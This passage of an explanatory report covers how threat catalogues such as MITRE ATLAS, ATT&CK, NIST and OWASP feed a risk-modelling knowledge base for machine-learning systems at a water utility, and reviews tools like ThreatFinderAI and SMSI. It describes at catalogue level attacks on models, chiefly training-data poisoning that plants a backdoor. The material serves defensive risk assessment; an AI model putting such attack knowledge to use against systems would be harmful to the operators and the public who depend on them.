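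*Finding Software Supply Chain Attack Paths with Logical Attack Graphs* (2025) adds compromised software packages to MulVAL and combines them with ordinary network attacks. An expert could adapt this to cover a pretrained model containing malicious code that gives an intruder a foothold on the training server. Automation may reduce the work of building graphs. *Automating Attack Graph Construction for Agentic Pentesting. Towards Neuro-Symbolic Vulnerability Hunting* (2026) keeps MulVAL's reasoning engine but leaves the accuracy of generated security rules to future work.

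None of the three Ben-Gurion University teams behind the MulVAL extension, FRAME and ATAG compared their scores with real incidents. *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, a survey of 139 practitioners, notes that little is known about how often deployed machine-learning systems are attacked, so there is little data for such a comparison.

A company could still test individual steps by paying a security team to attack a copy of its system. About 30 independent attempts would usually be enough to tell a success rate of 0.61 from one of 0.35. The tests would measure how often an attack works once someone tries it, but the company would have to estimate separately how often anyone will try.

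## Filling the knowledge base from public threat catalogues and keeping it current

An expert extending a knowledge base to machine learning can draw on frameworks and catalogues from ENISA, NIST, MITRE and OWASP that cover threats to AI. But these are mainly for human readers, and Spyderisk needs an arrangement of assets, a cause and a consequence before it can find a threat in a plant.

Senior and Taylor divide the work into three steps:

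1. Acquire the knowledge, by finding sources, judging their relevance and collecting what they contain about assets, threats, harms and controls.
2. Translate it, by deciding whether each item becomes an asset, a threat, a consequence, a trustworthiness attribute or a control.
3. Encode it, by entering the result in the knowledge base in a form the software can use.

Senior and Taylor found accuracy in ENISA's list of the qualities of trustworthy AI, translated it into an attribute of data, and encoded threats that undermine it. Transparency is on the same list but would be harder to translate, because it is unclear which asset would lose transparency or what event would cause the loss.

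### What the ENISA and NIST frameworks supplied

ENISA's framework has three layers, which run from general cybersecurity to the needs of one sector. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework has four functions that an organisation should carry out. Senior and Taylor matched each of these to something in Spyderisk:

| Part of the framework | Place in Spyderisk |
|---|---|
| ENISA layer 1: cybersecurity foundations | The computers and networks that the analyst has to draw anyway |
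| ENISA layer 2: practices specific to AI | The new assets, threats and controls |
| ENISA layer 3: needs of a sector | Impact levels, and some threats found only in that sector |
| NIST Govern | Risk assessments that support accountability |
| NIST Map | The system model |
| NIST Measure | Likelihood and risk levels |
| NIST Manage | Recommended controls |

They conclude that Spyderisk is compatible with both frameworks. This should make the tool easier to adopt, but it is weak evidence that the new entries are right, because almost any risk tool has a system description, a score and a list of controls, and would therefore be compatible too.

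The frameworks were more useful as lists of things to cover. ENISA sorts threats to AI by type of attack, which helps with threat entries. NIST sorts harms by whether they affect people, organisations or wider ecosystems, which helps with consequences and impact levels. Senior and Taylor also drew on two older ENISA reports, one from 2020 on AI threats and one from 2021 on securing machine learning. They next plan to examine the EU AI Act and ISO/IEC 23894, a standard on AI risk management.

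### What ATLAS contains

MITRE's ATLAS catalogue is closer to what a knowledge base needs, because it describes individual attacks and comes as a data file. The file lists tactics, which are things an attacker wants to achieve at one stage, such as keeping a foothold, and techniques, which are ways of achieving them. Some techniques have more specific sub-techniques. The file also contains mitigations and a list of relationships linking them to the techniques they address.

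MITRE's *Updates* (2025) gives official totals for version 5.0.0, from September 2025. The second column below comes from counting the relationships in MITRE's July 2026 file, except for the case-study figure, which comes from EC-Council, a company that trains security professionals.

| | September 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tactics | 15 | 16 |
| Techniques | 66 | 101 |
| Sub-techniques | 46 | 77 |
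| Mitigations | 26 | At most 37 |
| Case studies | 33 | 57 |

The number of techniques and sub-techniques in MITRE ATLAS rose from 112 to 178, or 59%, in ten months. Much of the growth concerns language models and agents. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that a project with 16 outside organisations helped develop or update more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques.

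The catalogue can grow by 59% without a particular plant facing 59% more threats. Of the 101 techniques, 18 come under Reconnaissance or Resource Development, such as reading the target's research papers or obtaining a public dataset. These usually happen outside the plant and harm nothing in it. Spyderisk has no class for attackers, so the expert would leave out most of these 18 techniques, or use them when choosing the frequency of a later threat.

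Each technique also has a maturity label, which records the best evidence that the attack works:

- Feasible: it has worked in research.
- Demonstrated: it has worked in a security exercise or demonstration on a realistic system.
- Realized: an attacker has used it in a real incident.

These labels don't measure likelihood and are better used for deciding what to encode first. In the July file, searching journals and conference proceedings is only Feasible, while searching pre-print repositories is Demonstrated. Reading a journal is hardly more difficult than reading a pre-print, so the difference presumably reflects which of the two MITRE has seen in an exercise.

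A platform field lists the kinds of system a technique applies to, such as Predictive AI, Generative AI and Agentic AI. The water works could use this field to set aside attacks on agents until it installs its maintenance assistant.

### How far ATLAS reaches into a plant

ATLAS covers the physical world where the model's inputs come from. Its tactic for getting into a system mentions edge devices such as sensor platforms, and one mitigation is to have testers try physical attacks that make a model misjudge its input. MISP, an open-source platform for sharing threat information, includes a copy of ATLAS in which one sub-technique covers physical countermeasures such as stickers, disguises and lasers.

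ATLAS covers the output side much less thoroughly. Only nine of the 101 techniques come under Impact, which MITRE describes mainly in terms of damage to AI systems, data and business processes. An expert who relied on ATLAS alone would find little to connect a wrong prediction to physical equipment such as a chlorine pump.

ATT&CK for industrial control systems is the obvious source for the rest of the path. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the October 2026 release has 78 industrial techniques and 26 sub-techniques, and the campaigns newly added to ATT&CK include attacks on US water utilities. ATT&CK also defines 18 types of industrial asset, which the expert can use as a starting point for a matching pattern.

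But the two catalogues don't provide the connection the water works needs, from the model to the controller. Fourteen of ATLAS's 16 tactics link to a tactic in ATT&CK, all in the part about office and cloud systems. The other two, AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging, have no link. The expert therefore still has to write that connection, as in the threats for wrong set-points described earlier.

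The choice of contributors may partly explain this. Cunningham and Dotter thank 16 organisations, including five banks and several security companies, but Siemens is the only major maker of industrial controllers among them.

### Translating one technique

Technique T0020, Poison Training Data, shows how much work the translation step involves. The table translates it into the threat of planting a backdoor.

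| Part of the Spyderisk entry | What ATLAS supplies | What the expert has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Poison Training Data | The kind of poisoning, here a backdoor |
| Matching pattern | No arrangement of assets | Training data, the algorithm it trains, and the parameters that the algorithm writes |
| Cause | No trustworthiness attribute | Training data loses authenticity |
| Consequence | The tactic Persistence | Model parameters lose authenticity |
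| Frequency | A maturity label | An estimate of how often anyone will try |
| Controls | Mitigations, including dataset provenance, an AI bill of materials and adversarial testing | The asset that holds each control, and any other control it depends on |
| Effectiveness | Phrases such as "can protect" and "can help" | A ceiling on the likelihood |
| Side effects | No links to other threats | Any threat that a control makes possible |

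Persistence describes what the attacker gains, a way to keep influencing the system. Modelling the threat in Spyderisk requires knowing which asset is now in a bad state and how. Both depend on the kind of poisoning, so one ATLAS technique can easily become four or five Spyderisk threats.

The mitigations need sorting too. A bill of materials can reveal that a downloaded dataset came from an untrustworthy supplier, but it is little help with river readings that the plant collects every minute. In adversarial testing, the utility's own testers add poisoned records to see whether anyone notices. This provides evidence about the other controls but doesn't block attacks, so the results should be used to set those controls' ceilings.

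Other catalogues help with different parts of the entry. NIST's 2025 taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, sorts attacks by what the attacker wants to damage. It distinguishes between poisoning that makes a model generally useless, poisoning aimed at particular inputs, and backdoors, which makes it a better guide to consequences than ATLAS's single technique. The OWASP AI Exchange, an open guide to AI security, treats data poisoning as a threat during development, which helps the expert decide where in the pipeline a control belongs.

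| Catalogue | How it classifies data poisoning | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | By the attacker's aim at that stage | Finding related techniques and mitigations |
| NIST's taxonomy | By the damage the attacker wants | Choosing consequences and splitting entries |
| OWASP AI Exchange | By the stage of the model's life | Placing controls |

A control may apply to only one kind of poisoning. The AI Exchange has recommended adding more clean training data, which can dilute general damage but does much less against backdoors. The expert should attach this control to the entry for general damage but not the one for backdoors.

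### ThreatFinderAI

*Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (2024) presents ThreatFinderAI, a tool that uses the catalogues more directly. Von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues converted ATLAS, the OWASP AI Exchange and an ENISA report on AI threats into graphs, then connected the graphs through shared asset categories and stages of a model's life. A user draws the system with 72 symbols for AI assets, such as training data, and the tool looks up the threats that match each symbol.

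This is much quicker to set up than Spyderisk's method because nobody has to write a matching pattern. But the lookup depends on which assets are present, not on how they are connected. If the water works drew its training data as an asset, the tool could suggest poisoning even if no outsider could change the records. Users therefore have to review the suggestions and discard those that don't apply.

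The main test used a platform for collecting and analysing clinical data. Four experts first made a threat model of the platform by hand and found 44 threats. Two of them specialised in conventional cybersecurity, one in AI security and one in data science. ThreatFinderAI's graph contained 96 threats, including all 44 that the experts had found.

Seven other people then watched a video tutorial and used the tool to recreate the threat model. None reported any cybersecurity knowledge. The original experts judged that four of them had found every relevant threat:

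| Background | AI knowledge | Found every relevant threat | Usability score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data science | Practical | Yes | 55 |
| Data science | Practical | Yes | 70 |
| Software systems | Theoretical | Yes | 85 |
| Software systems | Theoretical | No | 52.5 |
| Information systems | Little or none | No | 52.5 |
| Pharmacy | Little or none | Yes | 75 |
| Law | Little or none | No | 45 |

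The pharmacist's success is encouraging, but the test was too easy in that someone who accepted all 96 suggestions would also have found all 44 expert threats. More than half of that person's list would have been threats the experts had not included. Von der Assen and colleagues acknowledge that users still had to discard less relevant threats, but they don't report how many irrelevant ones each person kept. They also overstate the result in their summary by saying that the participants identified all potential threats, when three of the seven did not.

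The average usability score was 62. The researchers call this acceptable, although it is a little below the commonly used software average of about 68.

In a second test, a law firm considered using a language model to draft objection letters. Its architect chose only the OWASP catalogue. The tool identified ten assets, and filters for confidentiality and life-cycle stage reduced the suggested threats to three, one of which the firm already knew about. The case shows that the tool can narrow a list of threats, but not how it handles a threat that several catalogues describe.

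ThreatFinderAI then estimated losses in money, which neither Spyderisk nor the MulVAL extension does. For each kind of loss, an expert gave a lowest and highest number of events over ten years, a lowest and highest cost per event, and a level of confidence. The software turned these into probability distributions and sampled from them 100,000 times.

The results don't seem to match the estimates. The last column below shows the loss that should have only a one-in-five chance of being exceeded.

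| Loss | Events in ten years | Swiss francs per event | Most events × highest cost | Simulated pessimistic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection fines | 0 to 2 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 200,000 | 233,629 |
| Lost customers | 0 to 5 | 100,000 to 500,000 | 2,500,000 | 2,667,088 |
| Legal disputes | 0 to 1 | 200,000 to 300,000 | 300,000 | 582,141 |

In every row, the simulated loss is larger than the expert's highest number of events multiplied by the highest cost. The expert was 95% confident that there would be no more than one legal dispute, but it would take about two to reach the simulated loss. The software probably assumed more events than the expert did. Anyone who reuses the method should first check how it converts the ranges into distributions.

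### Monthly releases and retired entries

ATLAS moved to monthly releases in 2026. It had been gaining about seven techniques and sub-techniques a month, and the expert also has to check existing ones for changes. If the knowledge base always used the latest ATLAS file, a utility's risk levels could change between two assessments even though the plant itself had not changed.

The usual remedy is version pinning, which means recording the exact release behind each entry and changing it only on purpose. MITRE makes this fairly easy. The source register *mitre atlas* records a separate file for the May 2026 release. ATT&CK comes out about twice a year, and MITRE's *Version History* keeps the old editions. A new whole number in the version marks a main release, and a change after the decimal point usually means small corrections.

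A script that checks for updates should compare the files themselves. The July 2026 ATLAS file gives 27 May as its last modification date, so a script that relied on that date could miss an update. Release numbers have also changed format, from 5.0.0 to dates such as 2026.07.

Links between catalogues also go out of date. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for April reports that ATT&CK split its Defense Evasion tactic in two. The ATLAS file from July still has a single Defense Evasion tactic, linked to the old ATT&CK number.

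Some entries disappear. ATT&CK distinguishes three cases, and each needs a different response:

| Status in ATT&CK | Meaning | What the expert should do |
|---|---|---|
| Revoked | Another entry has replaced it | Change the reference and check whether the meaning has changed |
| Deprecated | MITRE no longer uses it and has not replaced it | Keep the threat if the attack is still possible |
| Deleted | It is no longer in the data | Keep the text from the pinned release and look for the reason |

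An attack can still work after a catalogue drops it. The October 2026 release of ATT&CK restored a mobile phone technique that had last appeared in version 11. In ATLAS's July file, 15 of the numbers between T0000 and T0115 are not assigned to a technique, including T0019, which used to cover publishing poisoned datasets. An expert who had cited T0019 would need the old release to know what the entry was based on.

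### Duplicates and old system models

The same attack often appears in several catalogues, and the entries become inconsistent over time. *poison ai training data*, a page in the threat catalogue of the cloud security company Wiz, links to ATLAS's T0020 but was last edited in January 2024. It lists the technique under both Resource Development and Persistence, while the July 2026 ATLAS file lists it only under Persistence. The overlap between catalogues may grow, because ATT&CK's October 2026 release added its own AI-focused techniques.

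In Spyderisk, a duplicate threat doesn't raise the calculated likelihood, because a consequence takes only the level of its most likely cause. But a duplicate can hide the effect of a control. Suppose the knowledge base has two entries for poisoning, both with a Medium likelihood, and the expert attaches a control strategy with a ceiling of Low to only one of them. The other entry keeps the consequence at Medium, so the utility would pay for the control and see no benefit.

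The expert can avoid this by keeping one threat entry with several references, for instance to ATLAS, NIST and OWASP. Catalogue entries belong together if they have the same matching pattern, cause and consequence in Spyderisk, even if their names differ, while entries with the same name may need to stay separate.

After an update, the utility should run its unchanged system model with both the old and the new knowledge base, so that any difference in the results comes from the knowledge base. An analyst can then check whether each new threat is realistic before anyone spends money addressing it.

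Unchanged risk levels after a release can also be misleading. If the expert adds a threat that uses only existing asset types, Spyderisk finds it in the old model automatically. But if the analyst modelled the water works before the knowledge base had a type for labels, Spyderisk could not match a new threat in which a faulty outlet sensor corrupts the labels, and the risk levels would stay the same. Each release should therefore list new asset types and relationships, so that analysts know what to add to their models. A construction pattern could add some of them automatically, such as labels wherever a training algorithm exists.

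Updating a live assessment every month would probably be too much for a small utility. Updating it quarterly would be more realistic, with attacks added sooner if MITRE has newly labelled them Realized and they affect something the plant has.

### Mapping with language models

Language models could take over some of this reading and sorting. Radaideh and Khreis (2026), in *SMSI*, tested part of the task in a student project at the University of Ottawa. Their software takes a machine-readable design of a cyber-physical system and looks up published flaws in each component. It then predicts which ATT&CK techniques could exploit each flaw and recommends controls from NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue.

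The lookups follow fixed rules. The prediction of techniques is the difficult part, and Radaideh and Khreis tried several methods:

| Method | Test set | A correct technique ranked first | A correct technique among the top suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM, a small model that compares texts | 45 flaws | 11.1% | 57.8% (top ten) |
| Gemma-4, a language model with 26 billion parameters | 419 flaws | 51.8% | 78.3% (top five) |
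| Gemma-4 | 302 flaws from another collection | 37.8% | 74.2% (top five) |

The last column overstates performance because a flaw can have several correct techniques, and finding any one of them counts as a success. Gemma-4's top five suggestions included only 35.4% of all the correct techniques on the set of 419 flaws. That may be good enough for an analyst who wants ideas, but in a knowledge base, each missing technique could mean a threat that the software never reports.

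Giving Gemma-4 hints from MITRE's databases did not help, and on the larger set it lowered the top-five result from 78.3% to 73.3%.

Radaideh and Khreis also trained a classifier on about 191,000 examples, most of which they labelled automatically by following links between databases. Its F1 score, which falls with both missed and false answers, was 0.757. When every technique counted equally, the score fell to 0.383, because the classifier did well on common techniques but got more than ten rare ones completely wrong. The test examples came from the same collection, so even the higher score partly measures agreement with automatic labels.

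They tried the whole process on an invented hospital gateway with nine software components and 199 known flaws. The process traced the Log4shell flaw to plausible techniques and controls, but they did not compare the full list with one made by experts. They describe the results as a draft for analysts to review and leave a study with working analysts to future work.

SMSI would be of limited use for the dosing model itself, which has no published flaws. It also covers neither ATLAS nor ATT&CK's industrial techniques.

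Other tests gave similar results. *SoK: Honeypots & LLMs, More Than the Sum of Their Parts?* reviews research on decoy systems that record attackers. It cites one result in which GPT-4 labelled logs with ATT&CK techniques with 72% accuracy, and another in which a later model reached 87% with only five labels to choose from. *A Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Kernel-Level Telemetry to MITRE ATT&CK* (2026) tests seven openly available language models on 347 attack scenarios on Linux computers. Raw logs gave the worst results and were often too long for the models, so organising the events into a graph first greatly improved the results.

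Newer and larger models would probably do better than Gemma-4 or GPT-4, but it is hard to measure how much better because experts disagree about the right technique. *ThreatForest* (2026) points to a further problem. When a language model both invents the attack step and labels it, there is no incident report to check the label against. Writing new threats for a plant that nobody has attacked would raise the same problem.

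Labelling an attack with the wrong technique can also change which controls are selected. *Beyond Single Reports* (2026) tests this by deriving one set of controls from the techniques that human readers found in attack reports and another from the techniques that software predicted. It covers 82 techniques and counts a control as missed if it appears only in the human set. This is a better test for a knowledge base than label accuracy alone, since confusing two techniques does little harm if both require the same controls.

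Language models may be more immediately useful for completing the system model. Huang, Poskitt and Shar built ASTRAL, a tool that reconstructs a plant's layout from incomplete diagrams before assessing its risks. Fourteen security practitioners gave favourable feedback on its usefulness and reliability. This feedback doesn't measure how many connections the tool got right, so someone who knows the plant would still need to check the layout.

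The expert could have a language model draft each new threat entry, then test the draft on two very small system models, only one of which should contain the threat. For the backdoor entry, both models would contain training data, a training algorithm and parameters, but the second would omit the link showing that the algorithm learns from that data. If Spyderisk found the threat in both models or in neither, the matching pattern would be wrong. The software could repeat these tests after every update with almost no effort. The tests would not reveal bad estimates of frequency or effectiveness, and the expert would still have to base these estimates on evidence from real or simulated attacks.
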